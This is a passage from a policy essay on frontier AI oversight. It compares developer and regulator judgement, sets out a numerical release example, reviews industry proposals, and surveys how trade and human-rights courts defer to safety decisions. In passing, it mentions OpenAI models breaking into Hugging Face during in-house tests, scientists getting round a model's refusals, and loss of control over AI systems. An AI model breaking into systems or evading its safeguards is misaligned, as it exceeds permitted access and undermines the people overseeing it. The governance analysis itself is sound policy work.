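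Finally, a company that decides alone cannot point to a government certificate after an accident. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would keep developers responsible for their releases and give them no blanket protection from lawsuits. Khan (2026), in a critique of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that liability does not undo a catastrophe. The victims' claims could also exceed everything the company owns. The best reply is that the prospect of paying changes decisions beforehand, though how much depends on the size and likelihood of the payment.

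### The case for a regulator

When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Companies still have their own reasons to be careful. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a food company, which will not last long if people know its products make them ill. They add that private and public interests overlap only partly. The overlap is probably weakest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

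Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs another month of testing. Each would wait if the other did, but a company that waits alone loses customers, so both release. If a regulator requires both to wait, neither loses customers to the other by doing so. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes the industry, including his own company, Google DeepMind, as locked in a commercial and geopolitical race in which progress outpaces understanding. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it loosened its safety framework in February 2026.

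A national regulator has power only over companies in its territory or market. TechCentral, a South African news site, noted that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The US government could ban the sale of an untested foreign model, but it could not recall weights that a company had already published. Regulation would still slow the race among American companies, which is a large part of the race that Hassabis describes.

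Another argument concerns legitimacy. Deciding how much risk of disaster to accept for faster medical research requires value judgments, and expertise in machine learning does not qualify anyone to make them for other people. Hadfield and Clark describe a "democratic deficit" when industry settles such questions through technical standards. OpenAI accepts the principle that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, but Khan replies that a government that merely ratified companies' proposals would not satisfy it. The legitimacy argument supports public control over the acceptable level of risk more strongly than over each release.

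The main objection to a powerful regulator is *capture*, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In one version, established companies design costly rules to keep out rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Amodei, comparing his proposal to an approval process designed by drug companies and so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Anthropic's proposed rules would spare small companies, which weakens the charge. But Khan points out that audits and tests may still impose a costly barrier just when a start-up becomes large enough to compete.

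Industry can also gain influence over a regulator without planning to. A regulator has to hire people who have worked at the AI companies, because few others have the skills, and it adopts the companies' methods of measurement. Khan considers control over the measurements a more durable source of influence than the wording of a law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This fits the worry about industry influence, but legislators who were cautious about a new technology might have produced the same pattern.

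The risk of regulatory capture is a better argument for giving the regulator its own testers and making it publish its methods than for leaving the decision with the company. A company that judges its own models under its own rules already has the influence it would gain by capturing a regulator.

A regulator could also be too independent of the industry and too close to politicians. After the June order against Anthropic's models, TechCentral quoted the R Street Institute, a think tank, which feared that officials could use the same power against any company that became inconvenient. Published criteria and access to a court would reduce this danger but slow decisions somewhat.

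### A worked example

An invented example illustrates the trade-off between knowledge and motive. Suppose companies develop 1,000 candidate models, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. Releasing a safe model brings society 1 unit of benefit, and releasing an unsafe one does 20 units of harm. The developer has the better test, which flags 90 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. The regulator's test flags 70 per cent of unsafe models and 15 per cent of safe ones.

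| Rule | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Total value | Value per candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release everything | 900 | 100 | 900 − 2,000 = −1,100 | −1.1 |
| Hold back what the regulator's test flags | 765 | 30 | 765 − 600 = 165 | 0.165 |
| Hold back what the developer's test flags | 855 | 10 | 855 − 200 = 655 | 0.655 |

If the developer acted on its test, society would do about four times as well with the developer judging first as with the regulator. But the company would have to give up the profit on all 135 models the test flags, of which 90 are unsafe and 45 are safe.

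Releasing all 135 flagged models would bring benefits of 45 and harm of 90 × 20 = 1,800, so society would lose. Suppose the company collects the whole benefit but bears only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. It gains from releasing the models if 45 is greater than 1,800 × *s*, that is, if *s* is below 2.5 per cent.

A company that bears 1 per cent of the harm loses 18 and gains 45 by releasing the 135 flagged models. Its profit is 27, or 0.2 per model. To deter it, the expected fine (the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine) must exceed 0.2 per model. If the authorities catch one such release in ten, the fine must exceed 2, twice the value of a safe model. If they can fine the company only after a model has turned out to be unsafe, only 90 of the 135 releases can lead to a fine, so the expected fine for each of those must exceed 0.3.

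On these figures, the developer's test is worth 490 more than the regulator's, but releasing all the flagged models would lose 1,755. So if the developer releases more than about 28 per cent of its flagged models, chosen at random, society would do better with the regulator's worse test.

Requiring a model to pass both tests adds little here. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the regulator stops seven of the ten unsafe models that the developer missed, which adds 140 to the total. But it also holds back about 128 safe models, so the total rises only from 655 to 667. If the regulator's test has the same blind spots as the developer's and misses all ten, the total falls to 527. The second test matters much more when accidents are worse. If each unsafe release subtracts 60 from the total and the mistakes are independent, the total is 547 with both tests and 255 with the developer's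 test alone.

The model leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the real share of unsafe AI models or the error rates of the tests, and a company that intends to ignore bad results has little reason to build a good test. The regulator in the example acts only for the public, but real officials may hold back too many AI models because the public blames them for disasters and rarely notices when a useful product arrives late. The model also assumes that delay causes no loss. If waiting for the regulator destroyed about 22 per cent of a safe AI model's value, the regulator's whole contribution of 165 would disappear.

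The calculation also assumes a single release decision and no rivals, so it leaves out competition between developers, harm during internal use and the chance to withdraw a model later. It assigns the same harm of 20 to every unsafe model, which is unrealistic because a few accidents may account for most of the damage.

### Designs between the two

In the example, society would do best if a regulator could see the developer's test results and require the company to act on them. Several designs are meant to combine the company's knowledge with the regulator's motive.

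*Enforced self-regulation* comes from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, who described it in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Each company writes rules for its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back for improvement. A company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law. California's SB 53 also makes it illegal for a company to break its own rules, but does not require an agency to approve them.

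*Management-based regulation* is a broader family of such rules. It requires a company to study its hazards and plan how to control them. American meat processors, for example, have to find the points where contamination could enter, set a limit for each and check that it is met. They don't need advance approval for the plan, although inspectors can later find it inadequate. Coglianese and Lazer contrast this approach with rules that prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a limit on emissions.

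Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best where companies differ or change quickly, and where a regulator cannot easily measure the results. Frontier AI fits both conditions, since techniques change within months and nobody can count the catastrophes a precaution prevented.

Their article also explains when a regulator must punish bad planning and when it must punish failure to carry out a plan. Let *Cₚ* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's eventual profit or loss from carrying out the plan. The company does not know *M* in advance, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, *E(M)*.

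- If *E(M)* − *Cₚ* and *M* are both positive, the company plans and follows through without any law.
- If *E(M)* − *Cₚ* is negative but *M* turns out positive, the regulator only has to make the company plan. Massachusetts has a law of this kind on toxic chemicals, and in one survey about 80 per cent of facilities had carried out at least some of the reductions they had identified.
- If *E(M)* − *Cₚ* is positive but *M* turns out negative, the company plans willingly and then needs a push to act.
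- If both are negative, the regulator has to enforce both stages. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

Punishing companies only for failing to act can backfire. A company that expects the regulator to hold it to an expensive plan may avoid planning or hide what it found. A frontier developer has the same reason to keep the promises in its safety framework vague. Any law that makes frameworks binding therefore needs to set minimum requirements for their content.

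Hadfield and Clark propose a market of *licensed private regulators*. The government would set the outcomes it wants, license private bodies that can achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and would lose their licences if they missed the government's targets. They could impose requirements and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines, so they would have more power than the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, who only recommend changes.

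Hadfield and Anthropic's Clark illustrate the idea with biological weapons. A government would license testing companies whose work gives "high confidence" that attackers cannot use a model to get better at making listed toxins. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and raise the standard as methods improved.

A government can count the accidents of self-driving cars and revoke the licence of a private regulator whose customers' cars crash too often. It cannot do the same for engineered pandemics, so the licence would rest on experts' opinion of the regulator's tests. Without a reliable measure of quality, companies may choose the most lenient regulator, a problem that researchers have studied in field experiments with auditors. Hadfield and Clark also say that the market needs enough customers to support several regulators. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers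 and suggests that the government might do better to test their models itself.

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases its proposal on bank supervision. The law would forbid companies to train models above some compute threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and watch meetings. At first they might only spread good practice from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence.

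A developer could thus keep the first judgement on ordinary models and lose it on dangerous ones, without new legislation. Supervisors would also see internal test results, including flags that the company meant to ignore. But Wills warns that supervisors might defer too much to companies that could offer them far higher salaries, or use their discretion arbitrarily, and that hackers might target the secrets they hold.

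Another approach is to require a safety case and put the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers in older industries maintain the safety case from early development until they retire the system. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. In the worked example, releasing a model without testing it loses 1.1 on average, so without evidence it makes sense to hold the model back. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would put the burden on the government.

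Buhl and colleagues note that either a developer or a regulator can act on a safety case, so it can be used whichever of them judges first. But a safety case does little good if the people who write it also decide whether it is convincing.

### Three proposals from the industry

In the summer of 2026, leaders of three of the largest AI companies published plans for outside control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all wanted independent testing before release and a single system led by the United States. The plans differ on what happens after a bad test result.

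| | OpenAI (June) | Amodei and Anthropic (June) | Hassabis (July) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | A federal testing centre, plus private auditors and assessors | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies |
| Who makes the first judgement | The developer | The developer | The developer at first, later the standards body |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody, on the strength of the test alone | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass before release in the US |
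| Main protection for developers | They may release if the test is late | The agency may act only on listed violations | Non-frontier models are exempt |

OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, once the centre has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

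Khan calls this closer to advice than to a gate. She accepts that disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks, but not for the catastrophic ones. The deadline would also make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She estimates that the June draft of the House bill implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. She also worries that if Congress displaced state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI wants, before CAISI had working tests, neither set of rules would protect the public.

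Amodei's essay sounds much stricter. He compares models to airplanes, points to the Federal Aviation Administration, and says the government should be able to block or reverse an unsafe release. This power would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He adds that governments may need harsher measures if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

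The accompanying policy document, Anthropic (2026), makes a more cautious proposal. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test their own models and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of their latest risk report. An agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

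Anthropic offers several optional limits on the agency. One would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. Another, "cabined discretion", would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

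With those limits, Anthropic's plan lets the developer judge first, subject to strong outside review, despite the comparison with aviation. Developers would not need the agency's consent to release a model. The evaluator would have the most important role in the system, since a favourable report could leave the agency with no grounds to act. Anthropic recognises the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. It also says that a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluator's job.

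Hassabis proposes a standards body that would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. That final stage would be close to regulator-first, because a largely industry-funded body would have to approve each model before release. How far American courts let a government rely on private bodies is a separate legal question.

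The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point, according to TechCentral. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told reporters that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He said international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready to become compulsory. If the companies that fund the body could veto that decision, the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

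The plans also differ over who designs the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of AI-driven AI research with developers and others. Hassabis would have the body consult the companies at first but later write its own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Having the body write its own tests is a better safeguard against capture and would make the second test in the worked example less likely to share the developer's blind spots.

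All three plans are weaker on models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI would add periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal systems, and Anthropic would require companies to report on internal models substantially riskier than their public ones. Hassabis's review is tied to release. None of the plans would have required outside approval before OpenAI ran the in-house tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

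## How courts defer to safety judgements made by others

Judges often review safety decisions on subjects in which they are not experts, such as pesticides, nuclear waste and imported beef, so they have had to work out how far to trust the body that made the decision. The most developed rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Court of Human Rights, the courts of the European Union and the federal courts of the United States.

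These rules apply to frontier AI mostly by analogy. Judges developed them in cases about matters such as food, aircraft noise and car safety, nearly always when reviewing public authorities. A government that accepts a risk on behalf of its citizens has a mandate that a company lacks, so a court's reasons for trusting a health ministry do not automatically extend to a developer. EU courts will apply their own rules more directly when they review the Commission's decisions under the AI Act, and American courts would do the same with theirs if Congress created a federal AI regulator.

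### A model that one country clears and its neighbour fears

Suppose Tern, the invented company with the doubtful biology trial, is based in a country called Averna, where a regulator must approve each frontier model before release. The regulator reads Tern's trial, asks the model 200 more questions, accepts that the five-point gap between the two groups of biologists is due to chance, and approves the release. Nobody at the regulator notices that Tern ran the trial on an older version of the model.

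Scientists in neighbouring Belmor then find a way round the model's refusals, connect it to research tools and run their own trial. The group using the model scores 15 points higher than the other group. Belmor's government concludes that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the resulting outbreak would spread across the border. It adds that Tern is one of Averna's largest employers.

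Averna's conclusion is weaker than it looks. If Tern's trial had 30 biologists in each group and individual scores typically differed from the average by about 15 points, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly eight points either way. The result would then be consistent with anything from a loss of three points to a gain of thirteen. Tern failed to show that the model helps, but its trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

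### The World Trade Organization

A government that wants to protect its farmers from competition may claim that foreign food is unsafe. So although the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) lets countries restrict imports to protect human, animal or plant health, it requires them to base the restriction on a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence. If another country complains, a panel hears the case. Until 2019 either side could then appeal to a standing Appellate Body.

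The leading case concerned Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. Europe lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998 and then funded 17 new studies. Based on these, it imposed a permanent ban for oestradiol and a provisional ban for the other five hormones. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory trade measures in place, and a new panel found that the science did not support the European position.

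In the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the judges ruled that the panel had gone about its job in the wrong way. Assessing the risk was Europe's task, and the panel's was to review the assessment. They set out how a panel should do that:

1. The panel identifies the scientific basis for the restriction, starting from the government's own risk assessment.
2. It checks that this science comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate. The government may rely on a minority view.
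3. It checks that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, which means that the evidence gives enough support to the particular conclusions drawn from it.
4. It decides whether the results of the risk assessment "sufficiently warrant" the restriction.

The panel had instead consulted six scientists and sided with the majority, or with whichever opinion seemed most specific and best argued. Under the Appellate Body's test, a panel may use experts at every step, but it may not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the government. An expert who disagrees with the government's conclusion can still testify that it has support. The Appellate Body lacked the findings to decide whether the ban was lawful, and the parties reached a deal the following year.

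Du (2010), in *Standard of Review Under the SPS Agreement After EC Hormones II*, describes this as a change in practice. Du argues that earlier panels came close to re-deciding the science, though they denied doing so. In a dispute over Japan's quarantine rules for apples, the panel resolved conflicts in the evidence by following its own experts and gave no weight to Japan's interpretation. Peel (2004), in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, had also found WTO judges less deferential than American and European ones. She argues that domestic courts can draw on shared public values when they weigh health against other interests. International trade judges lack such values, so they fall back on science, which looks neutral but cannot settle how much risk people should accept.

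The Appellate Body showed in its next major case how demanding the third step can be. Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples for ninety years, largely for fear of fire blight, a bacterial disease. Its risk assessment estimated the chance of each stage, such as an infected apple arriving and the disease then spreading, and combined these into an overall probability. At many stages the six assessors relied on their own expert judgement. Australia argued that each of these judgements only had to fall within the range that scientists would consider legitimate.

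In *Australia – Apples* (2010), the WTO Appellate Body rejected that argument and held that the lenient test covers only the underlying science. It required the assessors' own reasoning to be coherent and well supported at each intermediate step, because nobody can check a final probability without checking the estimates that went into it. Assessors may use expert judgement when the evidence is uncertain, but they have to explain it. Australia ended its ban the following year (Lewis, 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*).

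This approach suits AI because a safety case is also a chain of claims leading to a conclusion about risk. A reviewer who accepted Tern's choice of trial could still ask why a five-point gap in a small trial supports a rating of "Low".

The same judges gave no deference on whether a country had restricted trade more than it needed to for its chosen level of protection, which the SPS Agreement forbids. The panel had hesitated to judge for itself whether a milder measure would have protected Australia well enough, and the Appellate Body called its caution "misplaced". *The SPS Agreement Standard of Review under Article 5.6* (2010), a blog post that quotes the passage, concludes that the standard of review depends on the provision a panel is applying.

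If Belmor banned Tern's model and Averna complained under rules like these, the panel would review Belmor's ban. Belmor's trial is a respectable scientific basis and a 15-point gain supports its conclusion, so the panel would probably uphold the ban even if most experts sided with Averna. The panel would decide for itself whether a milder measure, such as blocking the model's connection to research tools, would have been enough.

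Belmor could also ban the model provisionally if the evidence were too thin for a proper risk assessment, as long as it kept looking for better evidence and reviewed the ban within a reasonable time. In the hormones case, the panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before a country could reopen a settled question. The Appellate Body thought this too strict and required only that new evidence from a qualified source cast doubt on whether the older science still allowed an objective assessment. That is a sensible threshold for AI, where a single new way of prompting a model can make earlier tests unreliable.

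But the panel would never decide whether Averna was right to clear the model, because the agreement limits countries that restrict trade and does not cover those that permit too much. Belmor could keep the model out while Averna went on selling it at home, and a user in Averna could still start an outbreak that reached Belmor. The SPS Agreement would not cover a real dispute about an AI model anyway, because it deals with dangers such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. Such a case would fall under other WTO rules.

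### A reviewer that can no longer sit

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. A proposal by 132 WTO members to fill the vacancies failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

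WTO panels still hear cases, but a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) quoted the organisation's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as saying that such a case "goes into the void". The United States did this in February 2026 in a dispute over tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. China, Brazil, the European Union and others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration.

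The Appellate Body's collapse shows how much an international reviewer depends on the governments it reviews. Deferring more might not have saved it, since the American complaint goes well beyond health measures. Still, an international AI reviewer would be vulnerable in the same way if one powerful state could stop it working by refusing to appoint its members.

### The European Court of Human Rights

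The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It gives national authorities some latitude, which it calls the *margin of appreciation*. In the classic case, *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), English authorities had seized *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex, and convicted its publisher of obscenity, although the book circulated freely elsewhere in Europe. The Court found no violation of free expression. It reasoned that national authorities are in "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries" and can therefore judge better than an international court what the protection of morals requires there. It added that this latitude is subject to European supervision.

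Protocol 15, in force since August 2021, added this doctrine to the Convention's preamble. States now have the "primary responsibility" for securing the Convention's rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation in doing so, subject to the Court's supervision. This wording also fairly describes any system in which national authorities judge first and an international body reviews their decisions.

The Court widens the margin when European countries disagree about an issue, when it is morally sensitive, and when a government has to balance competing interests in a complicated area of policy. It narrows the margin when countries largely agree or when an especially important part of a person's life is at stake. Three years after *Handyside*, for example, it allowed Britain less room in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), which concerned a ban on a newspaper article about a pending lawsuit.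 It held that the authority of the courts is a more objective idea than morality and that European countries agreed more about it.

Two later cases are closer to AI safety. In *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), residents near Heathrow airport complained about night flights. The Court gave the government a wide margin and focused on whether it had commissioned studies and consulted those affected. It found that the flights did not violate the residents' right to respect for their homes and private lives. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. The Court accepted that governments need latitude in difficult technical matters, but experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier, and the Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life.

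If Averna belonged to the Convention, one of its residents could argue that clearing Tern's model endangered life. The Court would probably leave the choice of tests and safeguards to the regulator. It would pay more attention to how the regulator responded to Belmor's trial, because Averna could no longer claim that it hadn't been warned.

A resident of Belmor would face a harder obstacle, because the Convention protects people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young Portuguese people complained that other countries' greenhouse gas emissions were harming them, and the Court held that the effects of the emissions did not bring them within those countries' jurisdiction. The Court would therefore not reach the margin of appreciation for people in Belmor, who also have no vote in Averna.

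In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), older Swiss women challenged their government's climate policy before the European Court of Human Rights. The Court gave the state little discretion over whether to protect people from climate change and what targets to set, but wide discretion over how to meet them. A court could similarly hold a government to a demanding limit on catastrophic AI risk while letting it choose the tests.

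### The courts of the European Union

EU judges review complex scientific and economic assessments for *manifest error*. They do not replace the authority's view with their own, and they annul a decision only if the authority was plainly wrong, misused its power or clearly exceeded its discretion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a company challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU feared that bacteria would become resistant, although its own scientific committee had not found the evidence sufficient. The judges upheld the ban and ruled that institutions may depart from their scientists' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

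Other rulings have made the manifest error test stricter than it sounds. In a 1991 case brought by the Technical University of Munich, the Court of Justice held that procedural safeguards matter even more where an authority has discretion. The authority must examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, hear those affected and give adequate reasons. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court added that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, complete and capable of supporting the conclusion. This is close to the WTO's test of coherent reasoning.

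Sweden was once in roughly the same position as Belmor. It objected when the EU approved paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, and went to court. In 2007 the judges annulled the approval, partly because the assessment had not dealt with studies linking paraquat to Parkinson's disease. The judges did not have to decide whether paraquat was safe.

Averna's regulator would have no part in clearing Tern's model if both countries were in the EU, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. If the Commission investigated the model and formally closed the case, Belmor could argue, as Sweden did, that the Commission had ignored important evidence. The judges would probably accept the decision if the Commission had discussed Belmor's trial and rejected it for coherent reasons. If the Commission had never opened an investigation, there might be no decision to challenge, since the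 AI Act does not require it to clear models.

Fines follow a different rule, because Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over them. Judges also look closely at the underlying offence. In *Chalkor v. Commission* (2011), a price-fixing cartel case, the Court held that judges may not rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

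Closer review makes sense for a punishment, because a punishment falls on one company and depends on blame, which judges are used to weighing. Oddly, though, the judges could replace a fine the Commission imposed on Tern with their own figure, but would apply the more limited review to an order to withdraw the model, which might cost the company far more.

### American courts

For forty years, American judges followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still learn from an agency's experience, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits.

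The ruling did not end deference on technical findings. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, for licensing purposes, that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radioactivity into the environment. The Court held that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Peel calls this the frontiers of science doctrine and notes that European courts reach similar results through the language of precaution.

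Courts still check that an agency has examined the relevant data and shown a rational connection between the facts and its choice, which lawyers call *hard look review*. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, decided the same month, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court sent the decision back, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

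Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains why judges require agencies to consider the evidence and give their true reasons. Agencies know more than the courts and legislatures that oversee them, and may pursue their own aims. A judge who cannot tell whether a decision is correct can still check whether the agency met these requirements. The same reasoning applies to external review of an AI developer's safety decisions.

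Giving reasons takes time, however. Caputo notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that a recent revision of the American limit on fine-particle pollution took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. Mark and Scher think in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that ordinary procedure may be too slow for AI, and that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could require approval of models.

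Judges also cannot assume that an expert agency is independent. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the rule that had let Congress protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal by the president. An AI regulator could still base a finding on good science, but the president might dismiss its head for an unwelcome finding. Judges therefore have reason to look harder at the regulator's explanation.

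Suppose Averna's regulator worked under American law, with a statute forbidding it to clear any model that gives "meaningful help" towards a biological weapon. A court would decide what "meaningful help" means and leave interpreting the trial's scientific results largely to the regulator. But it would probably send the clearance back, because the regulator had overlooked that Tern tested an older version of the model. The regulator could then repeat the trial on the right version, explain its decision properly and clear the model again.

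Congress exempted orders under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from this kind of review, so judges might be unable to apply it to a licence requirement like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

### How much weight a private standards body gets

Some American regulators rely on private bodies that know the industry better than they do. After a 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress gave a private organisation the job of writing reliability standards for the electricity grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves each standard or sends it back, but cannot write one itself. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires the commission to give "due weight" to the organisation's technical expertise, but forbids it to defer on a standard's effect on competition.

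Congress thus required deference on matters where the industry's knowledge is most useful, and prohibited it where the industry's interests are most likely to distort its judgement. A similar clause would suit an industry-funded AI standards body. The government could give weight to the body's methods for measuring AI models' hacking ability, but none to its opinion on whether an expensive test would drive out smaller rivals.

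The Securities and Exchange Commission more tightly controls the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed AI standards body. Most of FINRA's rules need the Commission's approval, and the Commission can change them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the Commission, which reviews the evidence independently.

Courts have made government oversight a condition of relying on private bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the telecommunications regulator use a private company's financial projections because the regulator kept the final decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case. On this reasoning, a private AI body could test models and recommend action, but a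 law that let it block a release without prompt government review would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Deference to audit

Caputo's 2026 article proposes a new standard, *deference to audit*, for courts reviewing decisions that government agencies make using AI, such as those on disability benefits. Because a judge cannot tell whether a model's internal reasoning is sound, the agency would have to keep a dossier on the system's purpose, data, test results, attempts to make it fail, and every later change. The agency would also need independent confirmation that it had met auditing standards. If it met these requirements, the court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable.

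Someone challenging the decision could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but general distrust of AI would not be enough. Judges would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped the audits. Caputo proposes dividing the auditing among units inside the agency, outside government auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central body for the highest-stakes systems.

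The proposal does not cover the release of frontier models, but the idea is easy to apply there. Courts would defer to a developer or regulator because it had let qualified outsiders test its work, which is a better reason to trust it than expertise alone. This approach would also reward a company for commissioning a hard test.

The presumption would be only as reliable as the audit behind it, and, as with licensed private regulators, there would be no accident record by which to judge an audit of biological risk. If an auditor confirmed only that Tern had followed its own framework, the presumption would protect a rating that nobody outside the company had tested. So a court or regulator should extend the presumption only to conclusions that the auditor had checked directly.

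Averna's clearance would receive the presumption if its regulator had passed a suitable audit. Belmor's trial is the kind of specific evidence that could defeat that presumption, but Belmor could run it only because Tern had released the model. If Tern had used the model only within the company, no outsider could have found the flaw, and the presumption would have been almost impossible to overcome. Auditors would therefore need to test more when a model is used only internally, and courts should apply a weaker presumption.

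### When deference is earned and when it fails

In *Determining the Appropriate Standard of Review in WTO Disputes*, Guzman (2009) finds that trade disputes also involve a trade-off between knowledge and motive, because the country knows more but the international judges are neutral. He concludes that no single standard of review fits all questions, and that deference should depend on which advantage matters more for each question.

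One good reason to defer is that any harm would be local. Guzman gives the example of a poor country that accepts riskier food in exchange for economic gains. An outsider has little standing to object when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit and can vote out the government that chose it. If the worst Tern's model could do was give bad advice to people in Averna, Averna's regulator would deserve this deference.

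Another reason to defer is that the first judge knows more, but the strength of this reason depends on what the first judge knows. The court in *Handyside* trusted English authorities to understand English morals. Averna's regulator has no such advantage in virology, which is the same in both countries. It does have access to the model and to Tern's records, but it can share these. If it let Belmor's scientists or a neutral expert examine them, this reason for deference would largely disappear. If it refused, a reviewer would have good reason to be suspicious.

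A sound process can also justify deference. The WTO's agreement on anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices, requires panels to accept a national authority's findings if it established the facts properly and assessed them without bias. Du reports that Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, a former member of the Appellate Body, explained this deference by noting that the agreement requires a full investigation, with public notice and a chance for interested parties to be heard, while the SPS Agreement requires none. Du finds it strange to defer on tariffs but not on human health, and wonders whether a country that voluntarily ran such an investigation before adopting a health measure would receive more deference. It should receive more, at least on questions of fact.

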